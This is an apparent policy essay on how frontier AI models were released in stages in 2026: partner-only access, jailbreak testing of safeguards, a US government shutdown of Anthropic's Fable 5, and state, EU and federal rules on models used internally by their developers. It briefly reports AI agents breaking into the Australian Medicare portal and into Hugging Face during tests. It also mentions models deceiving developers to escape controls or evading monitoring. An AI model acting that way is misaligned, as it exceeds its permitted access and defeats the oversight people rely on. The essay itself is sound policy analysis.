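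Limited access to Mythos Preview may not have been the main constraint on fixing flaws. Over three weeks in May, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed between these companies and open-source projects to the fact that the companies were repairing their own code, whereas a fix to open-source software usually needs a volunteer and a careful private report. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly argues that trusted access has to come with rapid prioritisation and an effective way to fix what defenders find. A longer restricted period would have helped the open-source projects only if more people had been available to do the repairs.

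On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best tools of this kind. With about 200 partners, the programme had reached well under 1% of them.

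### One model with two sets of rules

Anthropic made a general release conditional on first developing safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It said on May 22 that no company had such safeguards, and on June 2 that it had not yet developed them. On June 9, it launched Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

The change took only a week, partly because Anthropic relaxed its requirements. On June 2, the company described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but it then put off the precision until after the launch. It set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers would rarely notice them.

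Glasswing's partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on the same day. Anthropic said it would add more partners in consultation with the US government. It also planned to give a small number of biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still in place.

This arrangement replaces a single decision about the model with separate decisions about each ability and each group of users. Anthropic can relax the biology rules for a laboratory without giving it a hacking tool, and can tighten them again if something goes wrong. On June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic revised Fable 5's restriction on helping people build rival frontier models so that these requests also go to an Opus model.

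The drawback is that the public is now using the same weights that Anthropic considers too dangerous to offer without safeguards. An outsider needed somebody's credentials to misuse Mythos Preview, but needs a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets dangerous requests past the safeguards, to misuse Fable 5.

Anthropic's evidence on this was fairly good for a product launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. How reassuring this is depends on how many people will try after launch. If testers find jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $h$ hours is

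$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda h}$$

With $h = 1{,}000$, this chance is still 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.003, or one jailbreak for every 333 hours of work. The test therefore can't rule out a rate that high with more than 95% confidence. At that rate, 300 equally skilled attackers who each spent ten hours would find about nine jailbreaks. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show that.

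Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, though it doesn't claim that the safeguards are unbreakable. It now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks. A US government directive later forced Anthropic to suspend both versions for a time, which at least showed that withdrawal was possible.

### Gemini 4 Argon

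Google set up its group of early users before it had a new flagship model to give them. In early September 2026, it opened the Fairwind Program, which offered a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program is meant to give defenders an "adaptation window" and has more than 650 partners. Each partner had to allow only its security staff to use the model and had to use protections such as multifactor login.

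| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Fairwind partners, to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Security staff only; required login protections |
| By September 30 | Thousands of Google employees, to Argon | No hacking safeguards for internal teams |
| September 30 | Fairwind partners, to Argon | No hacking safeguards; Fairwind's rules apply |
| October 13 | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, to Argon | General release |

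Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that Google had not yet confirmed a date for a general launch but had said wider access would start with paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan.

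Leaving the date open was sensible, because a company that has announced a launch date is under pressure to keep to it whatever the evidence shows. But the stage turned out to be very short. The serious flaws Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average. If those found with Argon took as long, a partner who discovered one on the first day would typically still have been working on the patch when the public got the model. Partners had the smaller model for 41 days before general release, which probably helped them set up their procedures, but that model couldn't find everything Argon could.

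The 13 days may have been more useful for finishing safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers jailbreak resistance and independent testing for hacking and biological dangers. Google presumably started that work well before September 30, in which case what happened during the limited release had little effect on the decision to go ahead.

### How the cases compare

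| Release | Question for the next stage | Evidence gathered | Who could say no | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Do people misuse the smaller versions? | Forum monitoring; four research partners | OpenAI | None for published versions |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Jailbreak tests, inside and outside the company | Anthropic | Withdraw access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Are the safeguards ready? | Internal and independent tests | Google | Withdraw access |

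The two releases of 2026 met the last condition much better than GPT-2's did, because both companies kept the weights private. But vetted security staff were the only outside users, so these limited releases produced almost no direct evidence about how criminals would behave. OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 at least made the smaller versions available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

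A limited release to defenders therefore mostly provides time to repair software and build safeguards. It is less useful for learning whether a general release would be safe. Anthropic needed jailbreak tests for that, and it could have run them without outside partners.

In all three cases, the developer both chose the question and judged the answer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would select the early users. Giving the board a say in whether the next stage goes ahead would also make sense, but the board would need its own access to the evidence and a way to enforce a refusal.

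### Who pays for the caution?

Staged release gives an advantage to the companies that get access first. Glasswing's early partners included some of the largest companies, along with security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Smaller security firms had to compete without the model, and small banks had to wait while JPMorganChase searched its systems for flaws. The usual justification is that fixing the partners' software protects the most people, which is true of Microsoft or the Linux Foundation but less obviously true of a bank. Anthropic also restricted the partners to security work and later offered other qualifying customers the tools the partners had used. Those tools ran on weaker models, so they only reduced the disadvantage.

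The developer gets the biggest head start, and limits on outside partners do not reduce it. Google's staff were using Argon to rewrite large programs before any customer had it, and it had already freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in the company's data centres.

Independent researchers complain that they can't check claims about a model they can't use, and those who do get access may worry about losing it. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners required them to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and forbade publication without its written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* argues that a neutral board would also help here, because auditors would no longer depend on the goodwill of the company they were criticising. Restricted access does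 let a few researchers study a dangerous model that the company might otherwise show to nobody, as in the UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, but it can't replace the many people who find unexpected problems once a model is public.

Adding partners also raises the risk that outsiders gain access to the model. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 partners, 87% with 200 and more than 99% with 650. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview on its first day. A developer can cancel a login, and requirements like Google's lower the chance for each partner. But a developer with hundreds of partners should assume that some outsider will get in, and watch for unusual use.

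The hardest objection to settle is that companies stage releases for commercial reasons, because a company can have good and bad reasons for the same delay. In 2019, some AI researchers considered the partial release of GPT-2 a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" attracts attention, and a limited launch can also hide a shortage of computers. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscription plans for the first two weeks after launch and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity. It also described this as a rollout "in stages", although the reason was demand. The safeguard against distillation also protects both the public and Anthropic's business.

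Delaying a release to get publicity would be expensive, however. Anthropic kept its best model off the general market for two months while OpenAI was selling a close rival. A delay can also be useful whatever the motive, if defenders repair their software in the meantime. A developer could dispel much of the suspicion about its motives by stating, before a stage begins, which results would lead it to extend that stage. Anthropic came closest when it promised to wait for stronger safeguards, but it did not specify in its May and June announcements how strong they had to be.

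## Can a government halt a release at the last moment, or reverse it?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by Friday night the US government had effectively taken it off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies instead of the public. Both companies complied, and both restrictions ended within three weeks.

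### Three days on the market

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of this almost by accident, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and the order came about a day later.

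| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the way around the safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access worldwide |
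| June 26 | The department allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic kept both models online past the 90-minute deadline, then shut them down less than five hours after receiving a legal order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the deadline.

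### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, under the rules that limit what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that they don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

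Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The second case is a "deemed export", because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic suspended access for everyone rather than guess who was American. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept the service running for some American customers.

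It's doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Receiving the weights clearly means receiving the technology, but a user who types a question gets only an answer. The Harvard essay points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. The department could reply that foreign rivals can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with enough effort.

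The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. None of this slowed the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed the order the evening it arrived, despite disagreeing with it.

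### What each side says

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials first asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) adds that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". In that account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything.

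Some officials were worried before they heard from Amazon. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The title of a Semafor article, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, gives another possible reason. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a decision that part of the government already wanted.

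Anthropic says the finding was narrow and that it had received only verbal evidence of it. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same results. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the June 9 launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

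Nearly 150 security leaders sided with Anthropic in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The letter also asked that any future rules give companies appropriate time to fix problems.

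Many of the signatories use these models at work, so they had an interest in the outcome, and their letter gives only their "understanding" of the research behind the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is a better source because she had read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had given her the report.

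A bypass does little harm by itself if it produces only what users can get from other models without one. Officials could still reasonably worry that one gap in the safeguards would lead to others, because the model was better at hacking than anything else on sale. Resolving that worry would take evidence of how far the bypass could go, and Lutnick's letter contained none.

### What changed before the controls were lifted

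Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it is awkward for the government, which had treated the old safeguards as an emergency.

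Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

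In his letter of June 26, Lutnick said that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 and restored access for an approved list of organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 lasted another four days. Since the technical fix was fairly small, I suspect the promises about future releases mattered at least as much, but the department's criteria for lifting the controls were not public.

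### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 about a month after the company began showing the model to the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On June 26, OpenAI began a preview for around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation.

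No law required OpenAI to agree. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release, but the scheme didn't exist yet. OpenAI agreed because it considered this the best route to a wide release within weeks. But it objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", because the arrangement kept good tools from customers and defenders.

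CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on July 9, after 13 days of limited access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", which a White House official denied: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

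That describes the executive order correctly, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best model. After the June 12 order, an administration official had told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route, which would make its requests harder to refuse.

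OpenAI probably lost less than 13 days to the delay, because it had some use for the time. Fortune (2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before the launch.

### What a shutdown can undo

For a hosted model, the time the public spends exposed to a problem has two parts. If a release happens on date $t_u$, the government learns of the problem on $t_k$ and access ends on $t_x$, then

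$$t_x-t_u=(t_k-t_u)+(t_x-t_k)$$

For Fable 5, the first part was about two days and the second about one. The decision window is the negative of the first part, so the government's window for this problem was about −2 days. By acting faster, officials could have shortened only the second part. Shortening the first would have required finding the problem before the launch, which weeks of testing had failed to do.

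The shutdown didn't erase answers that users had already received, though Anthropic could check its stored traffic for signs of misuse. Customers lost a service that some had already built into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to search for every tool that might call either model and to disable or reroute it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, which limited the disruption, but the software defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

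For weights that people have downloaded, $t_x$ never arrives. The legal instrument would probably fail too, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. On June 16, four days into Fable 5's suspension, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and no U.S. order could have recalled them.

Five U.S. senators (2026) argued in an August 3 letter that sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which look more predictable. If many customers switched, the government would have less power to withdraw the models people use.

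### Did either action reach the models inside the companies?

The Fable 5 order did so only in part, by covering Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed its models. According to the British broadcaster LBC, an Anthropic spokesperson declined to say whether such staff would lose access. Lutnick's letter of June 26 let the foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. A company knows its employees' nationalities, so this part of the order was much easier to apply precisely than the part about customers.

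The order restricted who could work with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but American staff could legally keep using both throughout. It named only those two models, so Anthropic could also train their successors and use other internal models. It didn't require Anthropic to stop any kind of research.

The request to OpenAI covered only outside access. Limiting the number of GPT-5.6 customers could not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face that July, because those agents were running in OpenAI's own tests.

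### Can a decision made in a day be deliberate?

There is a reasonable case for a government to pause a model first and examine the evidence afterwards, provided that the pause is short and the examination is genuine. If officials believe that criminals are about to get a dangerous tool, the criminals could have it before a full investigation is finished. Pausing a hosted model by mistake also does relatively little harm, because the company can switch it back on.

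The June 12 order partly met this standard. Officials consulted the National Security Agency, spoke with the company for hours and tried to persuade it to withdraw the model voluntarily. Kessler testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call". But the letter gave Anthropic no specific finding to answer, and it applied "until further notice", with no date for a review (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The choice of a nationality rule also seems poorly considered, because the problem was with one model's safeguards against hacking. The rule accidentally cut off Americans' access to the model, and defenders lost access along with everyone else.

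I would call the order deliberate in that officials intended it and had tried something milder, but they didn't base it on a weighing of evidence that the company could see and contest. Most of the weighing seems to have happened in private talks over the following 18 days. A bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote on June 18 to ask what the technical evidence was, how long Anthropic had between the first warning and the order, and what would get the order lifted.

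The government was better prepared for the GPT-5.6 decision. It had known about the model for roughly six weeks by the time of its general release, and its testers had worked with OpenAI's staff. Even so, outsiders couldn't tell what result would have kept the model in preview. The voluntary scheme was supposed to settle such questions, but the administration kept the framework it produced confidential. In a letter of September 9, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to publish it, warning that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

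## What must companies do by law before using or releasing a model?

No law required Anthropic to ask permission before it gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, had been in force for nearly eight weeks. It required Anthropic to publish a plan for managing those risks, including risks from internal use, and to send the state periodic summaries of its risk assessments. But a summary could reach the state weeks after staff had started using the model.

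Each legal duty on frontier developers starts with a large training run, internal use, release or an incident. A duty that starts with release doesn't cover the weeks when only staff have the model, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

### California, New York and the European Union

SB 53 covers developers who train, or start training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company decides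 what the framework contains.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amended act leaves out the ban. It still sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register.

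The European Union's requirements start earlier. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers can sign a more detailed Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the strongest commitment on internal use in any of the three regimes, though each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

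| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training | No notice | Developer registers, but not its models | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| Internal use | Risk summary to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months | Risk summary to the state every three months | Disputed |
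| Release | Public report, due by the day of release | Public report, due by the day of release | Report to the EU's AI Office, normally due by the day of release |
| Incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
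| Can officials forbid the next step? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |

European fines can be much larger than American ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for one infringement, while an American fine of a million dollars is less than some developers spend on computing in an hour or two of training.

European officials also hear about a model much sooner. A training run that uses $10^{27}$ operations at a steady rate over 90 days passes the European threshold on the first day. The Commission may therefore know about a large model months before its release. Nobody will know yet what the model can do, so the notice mainly gives officials time to prepare questions.

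In California, the delay depends on the reporting calendar. Mythos Preview spent 42 days in wide internal use before Anthropic announced it. If a company files a summary every 91 days, and its filing dates have nothing to do with its models, the chance that a filing falls within a given 42-day period is

$$\frac{42}{91}\approx 46\%$$

The state would therefore more likely than not have heard nothing through this channel before the public announcement. Even a filing during that period might not have helped much, because the law requires a summary of risk assessments, not a list of models.

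The deadlines for incidents are shorter, but they apply to a narrow set of events. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the 15-day deadline never applied.

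### Does the EU Act reach a model used only by its developer?

The question is still open, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary that examines the arguments on both sides.

The best argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use is that it applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use. A model becomes part of a system once a company adds an interface and some tools, so a developer whose European staff use an internal model has arguably put a system into service. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. This last rule might cover a model that runs only in California but writes code for an office in Dublin.

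The heaviest duties, however, apply to models that a developer has placed on the market, and it isn't clear that a purely internal model meets this condition. Recital 97 of the Act helps to resolve this by treating a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves.

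The best argument against coverage comes from the same recital, which says the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A company could argue that a model running experiments for its successor fits both exemptions.

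Supporters of coverage can answer each point. A commercial developer seldom does research solely for science, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes this exemption as narrow. If a model writes the code for a company's next product, its work is arguably essential to that product. Article 2(8) protects activity only until the model goes into service, which is the point in dispute. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Pistillo thinks the provisions can complement one another if each is given its most plausible reading.

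On this reading, the duties probably apply to a model that staff use every day for ordinary engineering, but probably not to one used only in a handful of experiments. The dispute matters less for a model that later goes on sale in Europe, because the duties then apply anyway, and the Commission counts the model's lifecycle from the start of pretraining. It matters most for a model that never goes on sale, such as the model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the company intended to use only internally.

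### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, compares these three regimes with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from September 2025. It finds the same three weaknesses in all four, to varying degrees.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company can decide for itself when a staff trial has become extensive use. The RAISE Act also covers only activity connected with New York. The federal bill would enforce its rules only against systems released outside the company, however capable the internal ones became.

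Another weakness is that companies demonstrate compliance at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Products usually have numbered versions, but an internal model can get new training data, new tools or access to other models on any day. The two state laws don't define which changes require a new report between the quarterly ones. The EU requires a new assessment after a material change, but lets the developer decide what is material. Requiring a report or assessment after every change would be impractical, however, because a model like Cursor's Composer can change several times a day.

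The third gap is that regulators can't see what happens inside the companies. A model used only internally doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public one does. California receives summaries without the underlying test data, and nobody independently verifies them. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Regulators get involved earlier in other dangerous fields. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

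SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who report dangers. That protection could be more useful than several quarterly summaries, but only if an employee notices the danger and is willing to report it.

### What could companies report about internal models?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) that companies write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. This would deal with part of the timing problem, because the report would have to argue why the model is safe to deploy. Companies could use the same format for California, New York and the EU, and the reports could generally cover only their most capable or riskiest internal model.

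This would require a report when the event that creates the risk happens, rather than on a fixed schedule, and the word "substantially" would keep small updates from triggering it. In February 2026, Anthropic would have had to write a report specifically about Mythos Preview. But the proposal doesn't give a regulator the right to respond before staff begin using the model, so the company would still control any extra decision time.

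Charnock and colleagues describe in more detail what a report should contain. They list disclosures about a model's abilities, uses and safeguards, and about the company's rules for it, such as which uses are forbidden and roughly how many employees have access. They also admit that disclosure has drawbacks.

| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Cost of disclosing it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
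| Abilities | Scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing that internal models use | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up; testing is laborious | Publish after a delay; tell only regulators; test at major updates or every 90 days, whichever comes first |
| Uses | Kinds of task; how long the model works unsupervised; share of changes to training that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism | Publish summaries and give details to trusted outsiders |
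| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | May help attackers, or the model itself, to evade the safeguards | Publish summaries and give details to trusted outsiders |

The effect on rivals is the most awkward of these drawbacks. If a company announces that it has moved half its computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same, and the measure would then reduce the decision time it was meant to create. Telling only regulators avoids this, but then the public learns nothing and has to rely on regulators who may lack the staff or the legal power to respond.

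Charnock and colleagues concede that no remedy fully removes the damage to a company's reputation when outsiders dislike what they read. They argue that it is in a company's interest to identify worrying uses before they become serious incidents. That is surely true, but reporting those uses is less clearly in its interest, so a legal duty to report would probably achieve more than a voluntary template.

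### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
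- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training, which the state laws barely address. A board committee that learned of a problem in a checkpoint could stop the model before staff used it, well before any regulator heard of the problem. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements and leaves enforcement to the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

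### What would the federal bills let the government block?

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, in the House on July 23, 2026. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Trahan's office. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would audit the largest developers, which PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, describes as those with revenue above $5 billion.

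The bill's most important power for decision time is the emergency order. According to BillTrack50's summary, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the power covers development, it could stop a training run or a dangerous internal experiment, which the order against Claude Fable 5 did not do. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be up to $10 million, with possible criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk.

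Officials can make use of an emergency power only if they know there is an emergency. ARI also objects that the bill lets the developer of a dangerous model make the first decision about releasing it, weighing the benefits against the risks despite a strong incentive to release. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

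The Senate has made less progress. A draft under negotiation in September would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

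In a letter of September 16, which ARI (2026) published, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked Senate leaders for stronger rules, with mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The older Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing a model, but not before using it internally.

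### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

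Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent risk.

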